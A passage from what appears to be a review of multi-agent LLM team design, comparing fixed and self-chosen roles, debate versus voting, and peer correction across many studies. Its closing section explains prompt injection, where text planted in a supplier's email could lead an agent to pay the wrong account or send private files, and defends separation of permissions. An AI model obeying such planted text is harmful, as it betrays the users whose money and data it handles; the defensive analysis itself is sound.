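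Crafting is different because each move changes the materials available for the next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team had the same total token budget as the single agent, so its messages used up tokens the team needed for the work.

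Across all tasks and designs, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require several facts. With equal thinking budgets, a single agent matched or beat five kinds of team, unless the researchers made it much harder for the agent to use its context. The paper attributes many of the gains reported for teams to extra computation and differences in context.

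Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict each design's performance. From it they derived the rule of thumb that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and test suite in software repair and command-line work, but the evidence for a general threshold is weak.

The 260 combinations come from only six test suites, and results from the same suite tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the regression term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant (its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105). The single agent's success rate remained significant, and they take this to confirm the ceiling. But its coefficient is positive, which mainly shows that teams also do better on tasks that are easier for one agent.

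The regression explained about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. A simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. The detailed measures of coordination, including error amplification, therefore added very little predictive power.

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of an earlier version of the paper, Kim and Liu (2026) report that the regression model picks the best design for 87% of "unseen tasks". In the paper, the 87% refers to new combinations from test suites that the regression model had already used. Predicting success rates for an entirely new kind of task was much harder. The regression model also chose designs badly for three newer LLMs, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three on web research,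 but the centralised or decentralised design performed best each time.

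## Whether discussion among peers corrects mistakes

The argument that role separation makes systems brittle depends on premise B1, that agents outside a role can catch and repair errors made within it. The evidence so far is mixed. Peers rarely repaired errors in ordinary runs, but did so much more often when their prompts allowed them to challenge one another. Debate experiments test the premise more directly, because every agent works on the whole problem and can comment on everything.

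### How peer correction should work

In the usual procedure, each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After one or more rounds of this, the team takes a majority vote. In the counting problem, two agents might reach 686 and a third 658. The third could notice from the others' work that it never added back the multiples of 35.

Discussion among peers can correct mistakes only if the agents make different errors, since three agents that give the same wrong answer have nothing to disagree about. Their criticism must also change later answers, and improve them more often than it makes them worse.

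Different errors are useful even without discussion. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently. The probability that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.784

If nine agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. But the agents may all run on one model with a blind spot that makes them give the same wrong answer on 20% of problems. If each agent is right on 87.5% of the remaining problems, its overall accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote among three agents is then right 76.6% of the time, and adding more agents cannot raise that above 80%. If the blind spot caused all of their errors, voting would not help.

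Discussion could do better than voting, because one agent with a good argument can persuade two others. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories about this. In the theory of Choi and colleagues, an agent's chance p of giving the right answer is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one:

E[p_{t+1} | p_t] = p_t

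One theory assumes that the agents are alike. Under it, a round of discussion might raise an agent's chance of answering correctly from 70% to 90% or lower it to 50%, but the average stays at 70%, and any gain comes from the vote. Hu and colleagues proved that, under other assumptions, a debate can be more accurate than the initial majority vote. Only experiments can show which theory fits real agents better.

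### Agents that abandon correct answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the accuracy of teams' majority votes before and after two rounds of discussion. Each of the ten teams had three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On common-sense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. Seven teams got worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while six improved on school mathematics. The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%.

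In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Deferring to the majority is often sensible, since a lone dissenter is usually wrong, but it defeats the purpose of discussion when the dissenter is right. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases their number rose.

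These models are weak by current standards, and the weakest accounted for most of the drop in scores. Teams of three GPT-4o-mini agents gained or lost less than one point on each test.

### Five ways to make a forecast

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used it in five designs to forecast 100 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the future, with web search turned off. They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. The score has three parts:

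Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 for every design. Calibration error is large if, for example, events forecast at 70% happen only half the time. Resolution is large if the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

| Design | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
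| Pipeline with three stages | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents, answers combined | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Peer critique | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

The two designs built around discussion scored worst. Peer critique had the same calibration error as the independent agents, so its worse score came almost entirely from lower resolution. This is consistent with discussion pulling the agents towards one view and discarding useful differences between them, but 100 questions are too few to establish it. None of the differences between designs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no design beat the market price, which scored 0.152.

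The three questions on which the designs disagreed most show how each design can fail. One was about the price of crude oil, and the correct answer was yes. The pipeline's final forecast gave yes a probability of 85%, the independent agents' gave it 58%, and peer critique's gave it 12%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov interpret this as peer critique suppressing a correct minority, but the final forecasts alone don't show whether an agent started with the right view and gave it up.

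Another question was whether Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, which she did. Four designs produced forecasts of 83% to 87%. The agents that had to reach agreement started with very different estimates and settled on 35%, a compromise that fitted neither outcome well.

The pipeline failed on a bet about an American football game. The other designs had no useful information and answered 50%. The pipeline's early stages had to produce analysis anyway, and its last stage turned this into a forecast of 25%, which was wrong. A fixed role can create false confidence by requiring an agent to produce analysis even when it has no useful information.

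### Failed and successful discussions compared

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied failed discussions on a larger scale in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models. They then used language models and a taxonomy to classify the problems in 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Three people described the problems in 200 of these discussions in their own words, and 93.4% of the errors they noted matched a detailed category in the taxonomy.

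Failures to recover, such as ignoring a correction, appeared in 94.9% of the failed discussions. A high rate is expected, because a discussion that ends with a wrong answer has by definition failed to correct it. A comparison with 500 successful discussions, labelled without information about their outcomes, is more useful. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group. But agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed discussions and 20% of the successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong interpretation of the problem in 60% and 8%, respectively.

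The results for minorities seem to count against B1. Correct minorities lost in 13.5% of all discussions and won in only 5.8%. Even so, discussion helped overall. It turned a wrong initial majority into a right final answer in 20.7% of cases and did the reverse in 3.6%. Since correct minorities account for only 5.8%, most of these recoveries apparently came from elsewhere, such as retrieved documents or a second look at the problem. Ethics questions were the exception, since discussion overturned a correct majority in 12.3% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 3.3%. Often no calculation or document can settle an ethical disagreement, which may be why the agents followed one another.

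Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the teams at a time. Access to retrieved evidence had by far the largest effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two tests that require several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger teams suppressed correct minorities more often. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy stopped answers from switching back and forth but did not make the final answer more accurate. Teams running on a single model failed to recover more often than mixed teams, as we would expect if agents on the same model shared blind spots.

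### Groups whose answers grow alike

Agents may come to agree because they talk or because each would have changed its mind alone. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) separates these causes by comparing groups with the same agents working alone. The solo agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the groups ended up even less diverse than the solo agents. The groups also became more extreme instead of compromising, so the compromise over the Best Actress nomination is not a general rule. In 53 runs, every agent that held an opinion ended on the same side. A user who sees five agents agree may therefore mistake a single check for five independent ones.

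Removing roles does not prevent agents from converging on similar ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 topics, mostly using DeepSeek-V3. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Groups of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08, and groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. But groups with no defined roles or hierarchy produced proposals about as similar to one another as groups led by a senior expert did. The junior researchers did have a role, which seems to have made them less inclined to defer.

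Increasing the group from three to seven agents barely raised total diversity, because the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Diversity is separate from quality, however, and a language model that judged the proposals rated the experts' work higher, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the juniors' work. Greater diversity is useful when a team is searching for ideas or independent answers, but less so once the team has found the right answer.

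### Debate and voting at equal cost

Debates often beat a single answer, but they use more computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) controlled for this with 23 small open-weight models. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the paper compared such debates with a majority vote over nine independent answers.

| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
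|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| General knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The debates corrected mistakes. Agents made helpful changes in 7.6% of cases and harmful ones in 4.0%, whereas Wynn and colleagues found more harmful changes than helpful ones. But voting without discussion helped at least as much, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents had to read one another's work.

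Teams that mixed different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams running on one model. This supports the idea that peers need to be prone to different mistakes. But discussion added nothing to the benefit of mixing models, since the same mix scored about one point higher when Ferreira and colleagues had it vote without debating.

Comparisons between debate and voting are easy to get wrong. In one set of runs, debate first appeared to be 1.84 points worse than voting because long transcripts had filled some models' context windows, leaving no room for an answer. When the researchers reran those cases with larger windows, the difference fell to 0.06 points.

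Other comparisons mostly had similar results. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons with equal token budgets, and that debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap between the two methods almost disappeared when the budget was generous. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with agents that revise their own answers without seeing others' answers. On hard general-knowledge questions, these agents did as well as debating agents or better with all three models tested, which suggests that much of debate's apparent benefit comes from having another try.

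Some evidence favours debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a workshop study in which debate was 1.3 points better at equal computing time, a difference within the margin of error. In the same study, no team built from an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family.

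Most of this evidence concerns questions with short answers, where voting is easy. A team cannot take a majority vote over three different programs or reports in the same way, so discussion may be more useful for writing code or reports.

### Accurate criticism that changes nothing

A good critic doesn't help if the other agents ignore it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang and colleagues compared a team of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer with a team of three peers on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. The peers shared one conversation, and all three had to approve an answer before the team submitted it. All agents ran on gpt-oss-120b.

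| Measure | Pipeline | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful criticism that led to a correct answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms that the team resisted | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Average tokens per problem | 400,000 | 616,000 |

The pipeline's Reviewer was the better critic, but its team often kept the old answer. In one run, the Reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the team submitted the earlier one.

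We can estimate the balance of good and harm. Let π be the share of warnings that are correct, r the share of correct warnings that lead to a repair, and h the share of false alarms that make the team revise a right answer. Criticism does more good than harm if

πr > (1 − π)h

For every 100 warnings, the peers repaired about 18 wrong answers and revised about 10 right ones, while the pipeline repaired about 4 and revised about 1. These figures are rough because the rates come from slightly different sets of cases and a revised answer may still be right. They suggest that the peers gained more overall but put more right answers at risk. If a team's first answers are usually right, or its mistakes have serious consequences, the pipeline's resistance to false alarms could matter more than the repairs it misses.

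The peers consulted the outside evaluator less often than the pipeline did (1.35 times per problem versus 2.19), so extra feedback does not explain their lead. But they used about 50% more tokens, and the two teams differed in their approval rules as well as their roles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uptake. In the later experiment by Yang and colleagues, extra feedback did matter, since the team without roles recovered more often largely because it submitted more answers and so received more hints.

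Changes to the pipeline give only mixed support to the idea that accuracy improves when the Executor acts on useful criticism more often. In the original pipeline, the Executor changed its answer after useful criticism 33.6% of the time. When Yang and colleagues required it to acknowledge each criticism, which it could do without changing its answer, that rate fell to 17.5% and the team's accuracy fell to 82.5%. Placing the Reviewer's advice directly in the Executor's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline. But the Executor still changed its answer after useful criticism only 22.7% of the time, so something else must have contributed to the gain.

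The ranking also depends on the model. With Gemma 3 27B on 835 of the problems, the pipeline solved 65.6%, a single agent with repeated attempts solved 60.5%, and the peers solved 58.7%. The peers again acted on useful criticism far more often than the pipeline did (74.2% versus 9.2%), so responding to criticism is not enough to make a team accurate.

### What fixed roles give up

Discussion among peers does correct mistakes, and in several experiments it corrects more than it causes. But independent attempts also produce much of the gain, so a team with fixed roles loses less by restricting discussion than the brittleness argument implies.

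A team with rigid roles can lose independent attempts. If only the Executor may solve the problem, the team has one answer and nothing to compare it with. Removing roles does not guarantee independent attempts, because agents that work in turn can still read one another's answers before writing their own.

A designer can restore independence by having agents write drafts before they see one another's. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this called the *nominal group technique*, which comes from research on human groups. Of the arrangements they compared, it gave the discussions the highest initial diversity, but splitting the agents into subgroups did more to sustain serious criticism later.

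The discussion that follows can be short. In a test with ten mixed teams, Ferreira and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange of answers, then stayed flat through the fifth round. Stopping early also gives agents less time to talk one another out of correct answers. But for questions with short answers, the evidence gives little reason to expect even this exchange to work better than using the same budget to collect more independent answers and take a vote.

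All of this is possible with fixed roles. A team could have two Executors that solve the problem separately and a Reviewer that sees both solutions. If one answers 658 and the other 686, at least one is wrong, and the Reviewer can look for the step where the solutions diverge. If both answer 658, their agreement would be misleading, so the Executors should preferably run on different models of similar ability, or the Reviewer should be able to check the result independently, such as with a short program that counts the numbers directly.

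## Assigned roles against roles the agents choose

A second Executor or a better check helps a team revise a wrong answer, but sometimes the problem is the division of work. Suppose a user asks a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer for a calculation, then decides the result also needs published sources. None of the three agents has the job of finding them. A team is *adaptable* if it can change who does what when the task, the team or the conditions change. Revising an answer is different, since the team could redo its calculation many times without any agent looking for a source.

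Fixed-role systems use *static role allocation*, whereas *dynamic role allocation* lets an orchestrator, the agents themselves or a person change roles between tasks or during a run. Qi and colleagues point out that existing teams largely cannot revise their roles even after learning why a run failed. This could be a serious weakness if designers cannot foresee every case (premise B3).

### Four ways to allocate roles

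Dochkina compared ways of allocating roles in about 20,800 runs, with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic business problems, such as reviewing the security of a software interface or settling a conflict over resources between a chief executive, a legal team and a finance chief. A separate model gave each solution 1 to 4 points for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1:

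Q = (s_acc + s_comp + s_coh + s_act) / 16

| Design | How agents get their roles | What they know beforehand | Score, 8 agents | Score, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Turn-taking | Each agent chooses in turn | Earlier agents' finished work | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Announced intentions | All announce a role, then decide | The others' intentions | 0.510 | not reported |
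| Simultaneous choice | All choose at once | Roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

In a pilot with 8 GPT-4.1-mini agents on the two hardest kinds of task, turn-taking scored 44% higher than simultaneous choice. In a later test with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on projects with several phases, turn-taking scored 14% higher than the coordinator (14.0 against 12.3 points out of 16). DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, two open-weight models, also scored about 12% higher with turn-taking than with a coordinator.

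### What the comparison measured

Agents chose their own roles in both designs behind the 44% figure, so it does not show that they should. The designs differed in the information agents had when they chose. Agents that chose simultaneously often duplicated one another's roles, like the five agents in the earlier example that had to cover five tasks without communicating. Announcing intentions hardly helped, which Dochkina suggests is because agents could still change their plans. The coordinator beat both of these freer designs by about a quarter. In the pilot, chosen roles were better than assigned ones only when agents could see finished work.

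Turn-taking differs from the coordinator setup in two ways. Agents that take turns choose their own roles, and they can build on everything that came before. The coordinator assigns roles to agents that work in parallel, so none can use another's result. To separate these effects, an experimenter could have a coordinator assign the roles and then let the agents work in turn. If that team also scored 0.875, the freedom to choose would have made no difference. Turn-taking is also slower, because the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen.

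The coordinator is also not a fair stand-in for fixed roles, because it studies each task and assigns new roles to suit it. MetaGPT, by contrast, sends every request through the same Product Manager, Architect and Engineer. The 14% therefore doesn't measure how much a team would gain by giving up fixed roles like MetaGPT's.

The scoring adds further doubt. Dochkina acknowledges that a model acting as judge may prefer longer answers, and no human checked the scores. A judge reading a proposal also cannot see how the real project would turn out, such as whether the new security system would work.

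### Fixed roles and the capability threshold

Dochkina did compare fixed roles with freely chosen ones directly, but on a much smaller scale. In teams of eight, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a loss of 9.6%. On the judge's 16-point scale, these differences are about 0.3 points for Claude and 0.9 for GLM-5. The paper reports no significance test for either difference.

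Dochkina concludes that models below a *capability threshold* do better with fixed roles. To do well without them, agents need to judge their own competence, reason through many steps and follow the coordination rules precisely. This is plausible, but results from two models cannot show where such a threshold lies or whether it exists. GLM-5 also did 12.2% better with turn-taking than with the coordinator, close to Claude's 14.1% gain. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, gained 13% in the pilot. Both GLM-5 and GPT-4.1-mini apparently chose useful roles when they could see finished work, so better information may help a weaker model as much as a fixed role does.

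How often the agents sat out is weak evidence too. Claude's agents declined to take part 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's 0.8%, which Dochkina interprets as a sign that Claude judged its own competence better. But Dochkina attributes weaker models' poor results elsewhere in the paper to sitting out too often, which does not fit GLM-5's low rate.

Dochkina also notes that Claude scored only 0.689 in a separate test with fixed roles, well below its 0.875 with turn-taking. But that test used 32 agents instead of 16 and a different mix of tasks. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 in the same fixed-role test, so the low score may be specific to Claude.

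Across many tasks, teams of eight agents that chose their own roles used 5,006 different role names. But a "security analyst" and a "security reviewer" may do identical work, so counting names does not measure how much the division of work changed.

### Losing or replacing agents

A team may also have to adapt when its members change. Dochkina tested this with 32 agents by removing one at random, removing a *hub* (an agent with an especially central position), or switching a quarter of the agents to another model. In every case, quality recovered within one iteration.

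These agents worked in a complete network, where each agent connects to all the others. Such a network has no hub, so removing the chosen agent should do little more damage than removing any other. Removing the orchestrator of a star network would be a much harder test. A large team may also have spare capacity. In Dochkina's teams of 256 agents, about 45% did not take part, and a team like that could lose many members without losing any work.

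The paper also reports a resilience index of 0.844 for a design with fixed roles, 0.919 for one that coordinated through network links, and 0.959 for one that matched agents to subtasks by skill. This ranking favours dynamic allocation, but Dochkina gives no formula for the index, and the designs differ in more than their roles. Freedom to choose roles was evidently not enough to make a team resilient. Among the four designs in the table above, turn-taking scored 0.829 and the coordinator 0.774, while the designs with announced intentions and simultaneous choice scored only 0.580 and 0.589.

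Dochkina also lists sudden changes in regulations and priorities among the disturbances, but reports no separate results for them. Those results would be the most relevant to B3, because these disturbances change the job itself.

### Whether stronger models need less structure

If there is a capability threshold, structure should help weaker models and hold back stronger ones. Other studies give this idea only partial support.

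*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether agents can develop different roles without talking. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the total is 50 and the target is 53. If all ten agents raise their numbers by one, the total jumps to 60, and if they all go back down, it returns to 50. To reach 53, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

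Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 whose agents had personas, and 200 whose agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. With GPT-4.1, the personas and the added instruction made the agents' behaviour more distinct, but success rates did not differ significantly. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. This fits the idea that weak models struggle to divide work themselves, but the much stronger Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about the other agents. The personas gave agents a character rather than a job, so the study can't show whether telling particular agents to stay put would have helped.

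In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested assigned roles more directly and recorded the predictions in advance. Five models attempted 139 questions that could require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked as a single agent, as a team of a Planner, an Actor and a Rater, and in a design that wrote a plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Starace expected the choice of design to matter less for stronger models.

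The results contradicted this prediction. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst designs was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6, and the single agent did worst with both. These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gaps shrink to 14 points for Opus and 10 for Sonnet. Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model, then has a larger gap than either, at 20. The single agent also had different web tools from the other two designs, which may partly explain its disadvantage. The gap was only 6 points with GPT-5.5, and on the harder questions the three-role team outperformed the single agent only with Claude models.

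*PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a team of specialists for analysing public data, also reports benefits for strong models. With gpt-oss-120b, the strongest model in the study, versions with the specialised agents won 97.5% of comparisons against versions without them. But removing a specialist also removes the work it does, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of specialisation.

The best support for the idea comes from studies of single agents. In *Select-then-Solve* (2026), an instruction to reason step by step raised Qwen3-30B's score on short coding problems from 18% to 64% but lowered GPT-5's by 15 points. Canedo's results are less consistent. The format of a specification changed the average score by up to 0.17 points out of 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.67 for the smaller Haiku 4.5, which fits the idea. But the effect was almost the same for GPT-5 (0.92) and the smaller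 GPT-5-mini (0.83). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, typed contracts scored lower than ordinary prose (4.50 against 5.83). Each of these averages comes from only three trials.

Strong models can still benefit from structure even when its format hardly matters. Sonnet's score rose from 5.08 to 8.42 when Canedo gave it a description of the program's architecture as well as its required features. Structure can also be harder for weaker models to use. When Yang and colleagues enforced roles with typed messages, Llama-3.3, the weakest of their three models, lost the most runs.

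*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the kind of structure matters. In its experiments, a lead agent delegated work to others, using three versions of GPT-5.6. Letting all the agents message one another made no clear difference to the two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, but lowered the score of Luna, the weakest, by 4.4 to 7.1 points. Sol still needed rules about procedure. With little guidance, a Sol lead that kept working while its workers ran often acted on partial results or finished before they did, and it scored about 6 points lower than a lead that had to wait. The gap closed when the lead was told to collect every report first.

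### Matching the division to the task

The best division of work can also change from one task to another. In most of the tests by Samway and colleagues, a team had to rebuild a program by running it and reading its documentation, without seeing its code. A lead agent that used its workers only to explore and plan did as well as one that could delegate planning, coding and testing, and it cost half as much. But on 16 Python libraries that came with a file layout and empty functions, delegating the coding worked best, because the layout already supplied much of the plan. A designer who knows which part of a task is hard can save money by fixing the division in advance, but that division may suit the next project badly.

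Which model fills each role also matters. When Sol led a team of cheaper Luna agents that only planned, the team achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. The team did worse than Sol working alone when the Luna agents wrote the code.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, assigned models to roles as part of the run. Before a debate, each candidate model writes a proposal for a role, and peer review determines which candidate gets it. This method beat random assignment by up to 29.7% and giving every role to the same model by up to 74.8%. Both figures are the largest gains in any comparison, and a team made up entirely of a poorly suited model may be easy to beat. The method changes which model fills each role, but the roles themselves stay fixed.

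A designer can also let the list of roles change within limits. *Roles with Rails* (2026) presents SERO, a system that changes its set of roles only if the change preserves certain structural rules and improves the team's score. This keeps some of the predictability of fixed roles, but it depends on a reliable score, which a team facing an unforeseen problem may not have.

### How large teams have divided their work

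*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger teams without assigned roles. Up to 1,024 agents received the same prompt, apart from an identification number. Each agent claimed a piece of work on a shared board, completed and checked it, merged it into the project and chose another. On the five hardest program-rebuilding tasks, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. For one of these tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% to 50.9% with 128 agents and 55.1% with 1,024. Every team had six hours, so the larger ones also did far more work.

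Agents took on specialised roles as the teams grew. In the team of 1,024, several became integrators, which merged other agents' code. An agent with finished code could contact several integrators, hand the code to the first that gave a valid reply and cancel the other requests. When an agent's attempt failed, others with experience in the same area could take over. In the team of 128, two agents responded to some failures by having one of them handle the whole cycle of updating, testing and merging. These are clear examples of adaptability, but Zhan and colleagues do not report how often they occurred or how a team with fixed roles would have done. The agents' freedom was also limited, because they all had the same prompt, with instructions to follow a set cycle of claiming, checking and merging work.

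In other projects, a supervisor changed the roles. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes an effort to write proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The effort began with identical agents, and as bottlenecks appeared during the first month, the supervisor added roles, including a scout that searched the library, a proof writer and an agent that simplified proofs. Cursor's engineers likewise tried looser designs first, and after those failed they settled on planners that could create further planners. Both projects ended with assigned roles that were based on experience with the work.

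A much larger team solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents.

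OpenAI changed the division as the work went on. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other mathematical problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and shared those ideas between groups. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean.

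This arrangement kept the groups' early attempts separate, then let them build on one another's results. OpenAI's staff assigned the problems and reassigned the agents, so the adaptation did not come from the agents alone. The account does not describe individual roles within the groups, so it is unclear whether the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves.

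## Separate permissions and hijacked agents

When an agent in one of Zhan and colleagues' large teams failed at a task, another could take over. This works only if agents have the permissions for one another's jobs, but an attacker who gains control of one agent can then use those permissions too. The case for limiting what each agent can do, which is much older than language models, is therefore strongest when an attacker may have written some of the text that agents read.

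### Least privilege and separation of duties

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure computers in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs, so a program that prints documents should not be able to delete them. Another is separation of privilege, which works like a safe that needs two keys held by different people, so one careless or dishonest person can't open it alone.

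David Clark and David Wilson applied a similar idea to business records in 1987. Military security rules mostly protect secrets, but a company often cares more about whether its accounts are correct. Companies therefore practise *separation of duties*, in which no single person carries out a whole transaction. One clerk might order goods, another record their arrival and a third pay for them. A clerk who wanted to pay for goods that never came would need a colleague's help. *Commercial Security*, an account of Clark and Wilson's ideas, adds that a company can check its records against the world, for example by counting its stock. *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes on their work, points out that even authorised users are not allowed to change data in ways that corrupt the accounts.

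### Why language models break the old assumptions

Separation of duties relies on workers being able to tell an order from a document. If a supplier's invoice included a request for the company's customer list, most clerks would find it odd, because suppliers don't give them orders. An ordinary program follows the instructions its programmer wrote and treats the invoice as data. Programs sometimes execute data as instructions, but programmers can usually prevent this by passing the two separately.

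Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens. Training can make the model less likely to follow commands in the invoice, but nothing in the input forces it to treat the invoice only as data.

Separation of duties also depends on two workers rarely failing in the same way. Two agents running on one model may both obey the same planted text, so a second agent that reads the same email is a weak check on the first.

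Many agents do not follow least privilege. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes how agents usually run as a single user that can call any tool at any time, even after reading text from an outsider.

Limits on permissions still work when the model is fooled, because software can block a payment however persuasive the planted text was. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) build on this with the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they propose designs that restrict what an agent can do.

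### An email and an invoice

Suppose a supplier emails a company to ask about a delivery date and attaches an invoice for $480. An employee tells an agent to answer the email and pay the invoice. If one agent does everything, it has access to the inbox, the company's files and the payment tool while it reads the email. Text planted in the email could lead it to pay the wrong account or send private files to a stranger. If it also completes the original task, the employee may not notice anything wrong.

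With separation, a Planner sees the employee's request and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes the whole plan in advance:

1. Fetch the email and the invoice.
2. Have a Reader extract the amount, the account number and the supplier's question.
3. Pay the amount if the account matches the one on file.
4. Have a Reader draft an answer using the delivery schedule.
5. Send the answer to the supplier's address on file.

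The Reader is a language model without tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and stores the Reader's answers as variables, which the Planner can refer to by name but never sees. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the *dual LLM pattern*. Planted text can still fool the Reader, which may then return a false amount or write a misleading reply. But the planted text can't make the team send the company's files to a stranger, because the plan has no step for that.

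A designer can restrict the Reader further. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has to find a month's invoices among many files. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly added to the list of invoices.

According to premise B2, fixed roles remove information that agents need to repair mistakes. Here the designer withholds the email from the Planner on purpose, and the protection depends on the Planner not seeing it.

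### Attack success and task success

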